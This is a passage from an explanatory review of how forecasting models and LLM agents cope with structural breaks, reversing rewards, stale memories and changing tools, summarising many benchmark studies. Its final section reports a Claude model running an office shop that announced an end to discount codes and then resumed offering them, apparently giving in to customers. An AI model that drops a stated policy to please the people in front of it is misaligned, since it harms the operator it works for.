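The series with occasional jumps are the simplest test of structural breaks, and neither model beat the last-value forecast on them. The last value has the lowest expected absolute error when the level is more likely than not to stay the same, so a model that hedges against a jump by moving its forecast towards the historical average will do worse.

Jander and colleagues tested scheduled breaks, using series that alternately rose and fell by about 1 per step and reversed at fixed intervals. Chronos-2 did not reliably continue the pattern when reversals were 50 or more steps apart, and TimesFM-2.5 did not when they were 25 or more steps apart. The 200-step input contained seven reversals when they came every 25 steps, enough to reveal the schedule, but only one when they came every 100 steps. A single reversal gives no reason to expect the next after the same interval.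 Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of longer intervals between reversals from that of fewer visible reversals.

Road traffic switches between free flow and congestion without a fixed schedule. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three models on traffic speeds. The average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but reached 11 during transitions, when intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained as few as 55%. The overall average barely reflects these failures because most observations come from free-flowing traffic. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. If researchers identify transitions with hindsight, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss more often in those moments than overall.

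Evidence on how well models recover after a break is mixed. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that TimesFM's errors on data from a water-treatment plant peaked as the plant entered and left abnormal stretches. That made it a poor detector of lasting faults, but a forecaster should adapt to a new regime in this way. Models recovered less well from economic shocks in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Their forecasts overshot just after a shock had passed, and forecasts made after the COVID-19 pandemic remained systematically biased.

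*Position* (2026), a critique of these models, proposes that the main measure of adaptability be time to recovery, the number of new observations a model needs after a break before its error returns to normal. Used alone, this measure would favour models that forget too fast. The last-value forecast recovers one step after a jump in level, but while the level stays constant and the noise is independent, its error is about 41% larger than that of the mean.

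### Erratic forecasts on cloud data

Computing demand combines regular daily cycles with sudden spikes. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared six foundation models with the seasonal naive forecast and a regularly refitted linear model, using requests to Huawei's cloud service recorded every five minutes. The seasonal naive forecast beat all six foundation models on all four datasets, at horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps. At 96 steps on the second dataset, its scaled error was 1.40, compared with 1.71 for VisionTS, the best foundation model, and 5.06 for TimesFM. VisionTS did well mainly by copying the previous day. On the first dataset, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with the seasonal naive ones.

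In one case, Toner and colleagues compared Moirai's forecasts from three consecutive starting points. The first and third forecasts were reasonable, but the second was erratic and badly wrong. Moving the starting point by one step adds one new value to the input and drops the oldest. A surprising new value can justify a large change in the forecast, but if it had signalled a new regime, the next forecast should have kept some of that change. The quick return to normal suggests that the model was unstable rather than responding to evidence. One possible cause is that each step shifts every value to a different place within its patch, but Toner and colleagues didn't test this.

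The study's design also made the task hard. The models received 520 values, or about 1.8 days of data, so their input covered less than two daily cycles. The seasonal naive forecast had an advantage because it was set in advance to a one-day cycle. Toner and colleagues also used the smallest or second-smallest versions of some models.

No published study seems to have repeated the one-step test on newer models such as Chronos-2 or TimesFM-2.5, so we don't know whether they still do this. A more recent test still found high sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the input, with Moirai making large errors after an unrelated series was added.

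*CLOUDADV* (2026), which applies Chronos-2 to cloud workloads, argues that a zero-shot model suits drifting demand because it has no fitted parameters that can go out of date. This is true of parameters fitted to one customer's workload, but the pretrained weights still contain fixed assumptions about how demand changes, and those can be wrong from the start.

### Telling a model when a change will come

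Some breaks have known dates. Dudley and colleagues found that their small networks predicted best when they were given the time of a change in advance. They also tried giving this information to the pretrained network TabPFN. They left its weights unchanged and added a column to the input table that gave the distance to the change.

The disease data came from Thailand between 1980 and 2021, and each episode had 30 time steps around a change in government policy. The model received the other episodes in full as examples and the target episode up to the present, then forecast the next three values. Adding the timing column reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The advantage faded afterwards, as the change showed up in new data. Every version of the model, including the one without the timing column, also received the expected direction of the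 policy's effect on cases, so the 25% measures the benefit of knowing when the change would come, given its likely direction.

The financial test used announcements by the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose dates are public in advance. The model predicted the next day's level of the federal funds rate and of the S&P 500 stock index, although Dudley and colleagues describe the task as volatility forecasting. For both series, the error was lowest when the table included the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement, slightly higher when the same information was given as waves, and highest without it. Dudley and colleagues don't report the size of the gain or compare the model with the last-value forecast, which is a demanding baseline for a stock index and for an interest rate that seldom moves between announcements.

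A model may not make full use of information about the future even when it is in the input. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a second series that showed each value of a random walk 48 steps early, so the input contained every value it had to predict. The ratio of its error to that of the last-value forecast fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. In a real example, water levels at one point on the Delaware River predict those downstream about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream readings reduced Chronos-2's error by 6%, and that of a linear model with 840 parameters by 24%.

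### What a benchmark score can show

A benchmark score is good evidence of a model's accuracy on similar series, provided that the model hasn't trained on the test data. *It's TIME* (2026) warns that developers have probably included many public test series in their training data, and that the overlap is harder to spot in numbers than in text. Training on different series can also reveal information about the test series. For example, a model trained on one country's electricity demand in 2020 has indirect evidence about the pandemic's effect on demand in neighbouring countries. Chen and Wang note that the three leading models on GIFT-Eval are reported to have no leakage of test data, but that nobody has independently audited their full training sets.

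New private data avoid this problem. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) uses two years of daily electricity use from a single home. TimesFM, with 500 million parameters and extra training on this home's data, had an average error of 4.49, compared with 4.28 for a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained only on the home's data. Karaouli and colleagues take this as evidence that foundation models depend on how closely a new series resembles their training data. But another foundation model, TiReX, had an error of 3.78 for the same input and forecast lengths without any extra training, so the TimesFM result doesn't apply to foundation models in general.

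A score on real data seldom reveals why a forecast failed, because nobody knows what process generated the data. If a model forecasts a level line and sales keep rising, it may have treated the slope as uncertain, predicted that the trend would end, or been unable to represent growth beyond the range of its input. Simulated series can help distinguish between these explanations. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that Chronos-2 continued exact straight lines almost perfectly but fell short on exact exponential curves, which contain no noise that could explain the error. After further training on exponential curves, its error fell by more than half. The model was therefore able to represent such growth, but its original training had done too little to make it forecast that growth.

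## Choice experiments with fixed and reversing rewards

A forecaster sees the next value of a series whatever it predicted, but an agent's choices often determine what it sees. Researchers study this with *bandit tasks*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". An agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and tries to earn as much as possible. It usually sees only the reward of the option it chose, so if it stops trying an option, it can't tell whether that option has improved.

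### How often to recheck the worse option

Suppose option A always gives 50 points and option B currently gives 20. If the rewards never change, one try of B is enough, and every further try wastes 30 points.

Suppose that B alternates between 20 and 80 points every 50 trials, and the agent doesn't know the schedule. It will notice at once when B gets worse, because it will be choosing B at the time, but it has to keep checking B to notice when it gets better. The table shows the average loss over one bad spell and the improvement that follows, assuming the improvement is equally likely to come at any point between two checks.

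| Checks of B | Wasted checks | Good trials missed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 trials | 10 | 2 | 360 |
| Every 10 trials | 5 | 4.5 | 285 |
| Every 25 trials | 2 | 12 | 420 |
| Never | 0 | 50 | 1,500 |

Checking every 10 trials is best here. If each spell lasted 200 trials, the best interval would be about 20.

When rewards are random, an agent needs more than one try to learn which option is better. But if the reward rates are fixed, it should try the worse option less and less often. For options that give rewards 75% and 25% of the time, a formula that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 implies that extending the task from 1,000 trials to 10,000 should add only about four tries of the worse option, whereas trying it on every tenth trial would add 900.

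In many experiments the two options swap reward rates, so the agent can detect the change without checking the other option. Suppose the better option gives a reward 80% of the time, the worse one does so 20% of the time, and the options have a 2% chance of swapping before each trial. After a long run of successes, one failure raises the probability that the options will have swapped by the next trial to 11%. A second failure in a row raises it to 35% and a third to 67%, so the agent should switch after the third failure.

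An agent that assumes fixed reward rates would adapt slowly to a reversal. Suppose it has won 36 of 45 tries on the first option and 1 of 5 on the second when the rates swap. If it starts with uniform priors and always chooses the option with the higher estimated rate, it would typically need about 275 more tries before it switched.

Reversals are easier to detect when the right option is always rewarded and the wrong one never is, because a single unrewarded choice proves that the two have swapped. In such a task, *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%.

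### Rigid choices when rewards are fixed

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on a game about finding gold on one of two planets, X and Y. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials. The models saw their earlier choices and results, and had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning.

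In one condition, both planets paid off 25% of the time. The models almost always started with X, the first option listed, and usually settled on one planet. The *stubbornness rate* is the share of runs in which one planet received at least 80% of the choices. These results are for the least random sampling setting:

| Model | Stubbornness rate, equal planets | Switches after a loss, equal planets | Better planet chosen, 75/25 condition |
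|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 96% |

People in an earlier study split their choices between the two options almost evenly, 49% to 51%. At one setting, DeepSeek also chose each planet 50% of the time overall, but its individual runs were rigid, with some staying mostly on X and others mostly on Y. The preference for the first position explains the opening choice, and early luck probably decided where many runs settled.

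Wang and colleagues varied two sampling settings that control how often a model gives an answer other than its most probable one. The most random values removed Gemini's overall 61% preference for X and made DeepSeek switch more often after losses. The models still tended to repeat their choices.

In the 75/25 condition, an agent that always chose the better planet would average 75 rewards. Gemini earned 74.2 at the least random setting but only 50.1 at the most random one, where it chose the better planet 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, so most of the loss must have come from choosing the worse planet.

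Wang and colleagues criticise the models for rarely rechecking the other planet. But when both planets are equally good, every way of dividing the choices earns the same on average, and in the 75/25 condition each unnecessary recheck loses half a reward on average. The prompt didn't say whether the reward rates could change. Rigid choices would lose rewards if they did, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have persisted after a reversal.

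The study also fitted a rule that moves an option's estimated value a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. This is a form of the discount rule, with γ equal to 1 minus the fraction. The fitted fractions were 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets, which corresponds to a memory of about 5 to 11 tries of an option, and 0.17 to 0.33 in the 75/25 condition, which corresponds to about 3 to 6 tries. Wang and colleagues call this slow learning, but a forecaster that assumed fixed rates would have a much longer memory. An agent can forget quickly and still choose rigidly, because its estimate for an option it never tries doesn't change.

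However, the fitted rule doesn't describe the choices well. Wang and colleagues capped how strongly it could favour the better-looking option, and nearly all the fits reached the cap. If rewards are coded as 0 or 1 and the two estimates are 0.25 and 0, the rule at its cap still picks the option with the lower estimate 22% of the time. The models switched much less often than that. Something else, such as a tendency to repeat earlier choices, may have kept them on the same planet.

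### What happens after a reversal

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. For 50 trials, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the rates swapped. Across 32 runs, Centaur moved away from the option that had been better only weakly. In some runs it kept choosing that option to the end, while in others it chose each option about half the time, with little sign that rewards guided it.

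The original Llama 3.1-70B adapted better, although it was worse at predicting choices from a simulated learner. Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict well but act badly. Suppose a person repeats the previous choice on 90% of trials. A predictor that always gives repetition a 90% probability has a log loss of 0.47 bits per choice, much better than the 1 bit from guessing. But if the same predictor makes its own choices, rewards won't affect them. It will switch at random on 10% of trials if it samples from its probabilities, and never switch if it always takes the most probable option.

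Centaur's training data included a task with several reversals, so a lack of examples can't explain the result. Training it to predict people may instead have made it too likely to repeat a choice.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) mainly studied models built to return a quick choice from a list without written reasoning. The November 2026 comparison also included Minitaur, a smaller model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. In one task, the better of two options switched repeatedly. The table compares the first five trials after a reversal with trials 15 to 19.

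| Model | Better option chosen at first | Better option chosen later |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 36.7% | 85.0% |
| Intern-Decision | 42.0% | 91.3% |
| Nox | 55.3% | 82.7% |

The other models did worse, choosing the better option 43% to 55% of the time in the later trials. Intern-Decision is a fine-tuned version of one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 55.0%, so further training can also improve adaptation considerably.

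Minitaur chose the same option on all 800 trials. It gave that option a probability of between 56% and 93%, so always taking the more probable option would never produce a switch. If the software had sampled from these probabilities, Minitaur would have had a 7% to 44% chance of choosing the other option on each trial. Rewards may therefore have affected its output despite the constant choice, but never enough to reverse its preference.

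### Card sorting with a hidden rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test provides evidence of better adaptation. Players match each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. They have to work out the rule from feedback on whether each match is right, and the rule changes without notice.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave this test to 120 people and five models. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. They told participants that it could change but not when, and they rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position couldn't produce good scores. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people.

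The four models that beat people made more *perseverative* errors (continuing to use the old rule after a change) than other errors. Even a perfect player would make perseverative errors, because it can't know that the rule has changed until the old one fails. In the test's 64 rounds, it would typically face about six changes and make about six of these errors, compared with roughly four while searching for the right rule, so the models' pattern isn't necessarily a sign of rigidity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a better measure, which counts a choice only if feedback since the last change has already shown that its rule is wrong.

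Results differ greatly between models. In a 2024 experiment described in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25.1% after a rule change, about what guessing among four cards would achieve. In Hou's version, the seven open models scored 25% to 32%, compared with 50% for people. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur also made substantially more errors than people, both by keeping old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

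Hou also tested Claude 5.5 models that could reason before answering. They scored 63.5% to 66.2% on 74 decisions, while the open models scored 19% to 43% on the same decisions. These decisions came from only two people's test sequences, and each Claude score has a standard error of about 5 points. The results are still good evidence that some models of late 2026 can use feedback to follow a changing rule.

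### Why a model might fail to switch

An agent that keeps choosing an option after that option's rewards fall may be assuming that rewards are fixed. It may also favor a position in the list of options, explore too little, or copy the choices in its own history. The following changes to an experiment would help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is correct |
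|---|---|---|
| Belief in fixed rewards | Say that rewards may change | The agent switches sooner |
| Position preference | Swap the order of the options | The choice follows the position |
| Too little exploration | Show both options' rewards on every trial | The agent switches soon after a reversal |
| Copying past choices | Vary how often each option appears in the history | The agent picks the more frequent option |

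Showing both rewards would help an agent that believes in fixed rates much less, because it would keep giving the old rewards full weight.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether models copy the most frequent choice they have seen. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models invented histories of choices between ten buttons, in which the last choice was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, whatever its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, and mostly chose the button with the best reward so far.

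The larger model instead settled on a good option before it had found out whether the others were better. When it made its own choices over 50 trials, it tried on average only 65% of ten available buttons and 45% of twenty. Training by reward made the models explore more. In contrast, *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models earned more on average but more often abandoned the best option for the rest of a run. Both studies used fixed rewards, so outdated beliefs can't explain these failures.

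Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tried to measure exploration and repetition separately. They gave each option a score equal to

estimated reward + φ × uncertainty + ρ if it was the last choice.

A positive φ means the agent seeks out options it is unsure about, and a positive ρ means it tends to repeat its choices. A third parameter measures randomness. For people, φ was about 0.9 and ρ was about 5.4, so they acted as if repeating a choice were worth an extra 5.4 points.

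One task had two options with fixed average rewards. The other had four options whose averages drifted but tended to return to 50 points. The expected average of an ignored option moves halfway back to 50 in about 42 rounds, so an option that was once poor becomes worth checking. In the fixed task, reasoning before answering raised some models' preference for uncertain options, φ, to the human level or above. In the drifting task, reasoning usually raised φ, but it remained below the human level. In that task, φ was negative for the models without built-in reasoning, meaning they avoided uncertain options. In some comparisons, models that reasoned still lost no more reward than people did.

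A positive ρ isn't proof of copying. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same formula to three standard bandit algorithms, none of which gives a bonus for repetition, and found a positive ρ for each. An algorithm that chooses the option with the highest estimate will repeat its choice until new rewards change the ranking.

Blocking an agent's favourite option helps show whether its beliefs guide its choices, because if they do, it should choose the next most promising option. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used this method in a game with four buttons. One button produced red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. The player tested buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked, and then had to name the unusual one. Because only the final answer counted, the study could separate errors caused by gathering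 poor evidence from errors caused by interpreting it badly.

Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from poor choice of evidence by only 3.0. Several models interpreted the evidence as well as people, but every model was worse at gathering it, and people also chose better when the most promising button was blocked. The unusual button stayed the same throughout each game, so the models had trouble exploring even when nothing changed.

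### Telling an agent that change is possible

A direct test of the belief in fixed rewards would be to run the same reversal task with and without a warning that rewards may change. *Cross-Centaur* includes one task whose prompt warns that each option's quality "may change over time" and another whose prompt says rewards will not change. But the first task has four options and the second has two, one of them safe, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the warning. Li and colleagues warned everyone that the card-sorting rule could change. This may have helped their models, but they had no group without the warning for comparison.

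*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) provides a more suitable set of tests. Agents play a series of related games, including bandits, that share a hidden pattern. The prompt can reveal nothing about the pattern, hint that one exists, or describe it fully. One agent can also gather evidence and pass its history to another, so exploration can be tested separately from the use of what was learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash all struggled even with simple patterns. Some agents didn't look for a pattern, and some recognised it but didn't use it reliably. Others relied so heavily on information in the prompt that they played the game worse.

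*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) tested agents that had three groups of equivalent tools for scheduling meetings. Only one group worked at a time, and which one worked sometimes changed without notice. In control runs, the working group stayed the same. The order of the tools varied between runs. The main score was the product of the shares of tool calls that went to the working group after each possible change. A second version of the prompt told agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to try another group after a failure.

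| Model | Score with the usual prompt | Score with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 often called several groups at once, including the right one, so it completed most tasks despite its low original score. After a return to an earlier group, 52% of its calls went to the working group, the same share as in the matching control with no new change. The low score therefore doesn't show that it failed to notice changes, and much of its improvement probably came from dropping unnecessary calls. DeepSeek's share fell from 86% in the control to 53% after a return to the earlier group and 40% after a move to a new one, so the change did affect its choices.

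The added instruction gave agents a way to respond to failure but no information about how likely a change was. The gains show that two models could follow a better strategy, but they do not show that these models had previously believed the tools would stay reliable. The weaker models' small gains are equally ambiguous, because those models may not have been able to follow the instruction consistently.

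### Limits of these experiments

Most of these tasks last no more than a few hundred choices, and their rewards or rules change in artificial ways. In card sorting and Ye's tool task, a failure is strong evidence about the current rule or tool. When two options are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time, even the better one fails about once in five tries. An agent that does well when one failure proves that the rule has changed may therefore do badly when failures are common.

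The method of turning a model's output into a choice can also change the result. In Hou's card-sorting test, Minitaur, with the same weights, repeated the previous wrong rule on 48% of trials when it always took its most probable answer, but on only 17% when it sampled. Its accuracy was also lower with sampling (27% versus 34%), so fewer perseverative errors did not mean better adaptation.

Wording had less effect when Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 15 variants of the card-sorting task, including different temperatures, stories and roles, and its behaviour stayed broadly the same. They did not repeat this check with the other models, and the variants don't show what would happen without the warning that the rule could change.

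Many of the clearest failures come from models that are small, old or trained for a special purpose, such as Centaur and Minitaur. More recent studies examined GPT-5.5 and the Claude 5.5 models, but neither study tested them on noisy rewards that reverse.

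## Long-running agents and evidence that expires

In most of the choice experiments, each model's input included a full record of its earlier choices and results. An agent that orders stock for a shop over several months produces far more history than a model's input can hold. Software around the model has to select and shorten that history, and what it keeps affects how readily the agent responds to change.

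### How software assembles an agent's input

At each step, the input usually combines four kinds of text:

- instructions from the developer or owner, which stay in force until somebody edits them
- the most recent messages, actions and results, in full
- older notes that a search program retrieves, often because their wording resembles the current task
- summaries of the rest of the history, which a model often writes

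The same model can respond to a change in its environment in different ways, depending on which past results the software puts in its input. Suppose the model gives every result in its input equal weight. If the software supplies the last 20 results, the agent's estimates are averages over a sliding window. If it supplies all the results, they are averages over the whole history. If it retrieves only the most successful past cases, the agent may copy actions from a regime that ended long ago.

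A summary can remove all the evidence of a change. If software shortens HHHHHTTTTT to "five heads and five tails", it discards the order, which held all the evidence of a swap. Written lessons carry a similar risk. If the lesson "Supplier A is cheapest" has no date, the model can't tell whether it was written before or after a price rise.

Run and Ding separate two points where an agent can fail. The right evidence may never reach the model, or it may reach the model but influence the action too little. Researchers can tell these apart by putting that evidence directly into the input and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

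### Evidence with a limited lifetime

In their July 2026 survey of in-context reinforcement learning, Run and Ding treat each piece of an agent's input as valid only for a time. Its value at a given moment is

expected reward with the item − expected reward without it.

A negative value means that the item misleads the agent. An item's age alone doesn't determine its value. A note about last winter's demand may be useless in July and valuable again in December, while yesterday's result is misleading if the rule changed overnight.

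The survey classifies changing environments with three questions:

- **What changes?** It may be the rewards, the effects of actions, the information the agent can observe, or the tools it can use.
- **How does the change unfold?** It may be sudden, gradual or recurring.
- **How visible is it?** Somebody may announce it, the agent may be able to infer it from results, or the signs may appear only much later.

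An agent should drop old evidence after a sudden, permanent change, favour recent evidence when the world drifts gradually, and store old evidence for later use when regimes recur. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing any memory system on one case where it should discard old evidence and another where it should recover old evidence. An agent that uses only recent results would pass the first test and fail the second.

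They also argue that average reward doesn't show whether an agent adapts. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 tasks, and a rule changes halfway through. The first succeeds on 90% of tasks before the change and 50% afterwards, and never recovers. The second succeeds on 75% before the change, falls to 25% for 100 tasks, and then returns to 75%. Both average 70%, although only the second adapted to the new rule.

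Recovery time, the time an agent takes to return to a chosen share of the best possible performance, would distinguish these agents. *Dynamic regret* compares the agent at every step with the best policy for the environment at that step. In a simple task like this one, both agents have the same total dynamic regret because they face the same best policy and earn the same total reward. Researchers can see the difference only if they plot dynamic regret over time.

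A third measure, *stale-context sensitivity*, is the drop in performance when researchers add outdated evidence to an otherwise valid input. It isolates the harm from old evidence better than the other two measures, because an agent can also recover slowly when the new task is hard.

### Late parcels and a price rise

Suppose a shop's agent chooses between two couriers. Courier A delivers 90% of parcels on time and courier B 80%, and these rates never change. An agent that reacts to streaks might behave as follows:

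1. It uses courier A, the better choice.
2. Two parcels in a row arrive late, which happens about once every 110 parcels by chance.
3. The agent records that courier A has become unreliable and switches to B.
4. After about 30 parcels, B also has two late deliveries in a row, and the agent switches back.

Over 1,000 parcels, this agent changes courier about 14 times and sends 21% of the parcels with the worse courier. About 21 more parcels arrive late than if it had stayed with A.

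Now suppose the agent buys stock from a supplier that charged £10 on each of the last 500 orders. The supplier raises its price to £14, while a rival charges £12. An agent that averages over its history makes the opposite mistake:

1. The first £14 invoice arrives, which is enough to show that the price has changed.
2. The agent's average rises to only £10.01, so the old supplier still looks cheaper.
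3. It keeps buying there for about 500 more orders, until the average reaches £12.
4. By then it has overpaid by about £1,000.

The table shows what happens if one agent handles both jobs with a single discount factor. The courier column assumes that the agent sees a long record of results for both couriers.

| Discount factor | Chance of ranking the couriers wrongly | Orders at the old supplier after the rise | Overpayment |
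|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 7 | £14 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 35 | £70 |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 69 | £138 |
| 1 (plain average) | close to 0 | about 500 | about £1,000 |

No row suits both jobs, because you can learn the price from one invoice but almost nothing about a courier from one late parcel. The jobs are the two extreme cases of the steady-state rule for hidden levels, where the best discount factor is 0 for the price and 1 for the delivery rates.

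### Outdated facts beside current ones

Language models often fail to use an update even when it is in the prompt. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced any earlier ones they conflicted with. Each of 74 questions came with four statements. In one version, these were the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

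Both models answered every question correctly in the first version. With the outdated fact present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and the models gave the outdated answer in all 50 new errors. In a separate test on 100 questions, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45% to 32%, although the current fact was always among the retrieved statements.

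The models may have made these errors because they favored familiar answers, not because they assumed that facts stay fixed. The updates often contradicted general knowledge, for example by naming Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Poikarayil and colleagues note that reversing the order of the facts, or using unfamiliar names, would distinguish between the two explanations.

People often reveal a change without stating it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The paper's benchmark has 400 such scenarios, embedded in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. One question asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another is worded as if it did, and a third requires the model to apply the change unprompted, for example by not suggesting a bicycle for this week's commute.

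| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Must apply the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was the best of the models tested without a memory system, but it scored 22% on questions with a false assumption. A model can therefore recognise a change when asked about it and still go along with a user who overlooks it.

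LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered 56% of those wrongly. The errors began when it stored the evidence. Its search found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update. CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built, instead decides when storing new evidence whether to keep each related memory, replace it, or mark it as stale or uncertain.

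CUPMEM's large gain is good evidence for revising memories when new information arrives, but every scenario contains a change, so the scores don't penalise a system for discarding facts that still hold. The cycling memory also becomes useful again once the broken leg heals.

### Disagreement without change

Two memories can conflict even if nothing has changed, because one may be mistaken or each may be right in different circumstances. *MemConflict* (2026) scores true updates, contradictions and conditional preferences as separate cases. An agent that always trusts its newest memory treats all three as updates, much as the streak-following agent treats two late parcels as a change in courier quality.

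*MoM* (2026) tests this with 140 cases in which two reports place an object in different locations, with no sign of which is more recent or reliable, until a later check settles the question. Keeping the conflict open until the check and then recording the resolution gave 97.9% correct answers afterwards, compared with 57.1% for a store that simply kept all the reports. Before the check, a store that kept only the latest report gave one confident answer, which was right about half the time.

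Compared with a newest-wins rule, the more cautious software in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reduced the rate of incorrect overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but it left more cases undecided. Conflicts are also hard to find. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a program that looked for opposing wording detected only 18% of them.

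### Judging how long a fact will last

An agent can also ask for fresh information before any contradiction appears. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested when models do this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). They wrote conversations for 76 scenarios, from stock prices to archived records, each ending with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. They varied how much time passed before the final question and had people judge which action was better. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on cases where people preferred a new call and its accuracy on cases where they didn't, so guessing gives 50%.

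Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. The pipeline largely guaranteed this result, because the versions with short and long delays contained identical text. With timestamps, no model exceeded 65%. Most called tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, which suggests they used the number of messages as a rough measure of age.

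Cheng and colleagues conclude that agents assume a stationary context by default. The OpenAI and Qwen models fit that conclusion, since they seldom called a tool again when they had no timestamps. But Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called one almost every time, as if nearly everything had expired. Neither habit alone shows what a model expects about the world, because a general tendency to call tools or to answer quickly would have the same effect.

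### Tools that change

Developers change software tools by renaming fields, splitting functions or retiring old versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that such changes led agents into redundant trial and error, which it attributes to disrupted workflows rather than a loss of basic skill with tools. According to *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026), agents' ability to adapt to a changed tool while their memory still holds the old interface had not been tested as of July 2026.

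*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has since tested something close to this. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains and six successive versions of the available tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, completed only 42.3% of tasks. But the models in this comparison had no skills learned from earlier versions, so the score mainly reflects how hard it is to find and use the right tools.

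In a second, more informative experiment, agents began with the same library of written skills. The researchers then left the library unchanged, rebuilt it for each new version, or updated it only where needed.

| Skill library | DeepSeek-V3.2 success | GPT-5.5 success | Maintenance tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 33.9% | 39.6% | none |
| Rebuilt each time | 34.6% | 39.0% | 1.27 million and 1.45 million |
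| Updated where needed | 36.8% | 40.8% | 0.77 million and 1.01 million |

Agents that kept the library unchanged scored only 1 to 3 percentage points lower than agents that updated it, so outdated skills explained a modest part of the failure rate, though they could still do harm in particular cases. In one tool version, two automated skill-learning methods scored zero on tasks whose best route had become longer, while an agent without stored skills scored 11%.

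### A shop in an office

Real deployments are harder to interpret than benchmarks. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model kept notes because the full history would not fit in its input. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The model then announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

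This looks like a return to an outdated policy, but the model may instead have lost track of its decision or given in to customers who asked for discounts. Anthropic suspected that the model's training to be helpful had made it too accommodating. Separating an assumption about change from these other causes would require repeated runs from the same point, with and without the old discount notes. Trading records are even more ambiguous, because chance can make a sound strategy lose money or an outdated one profit.

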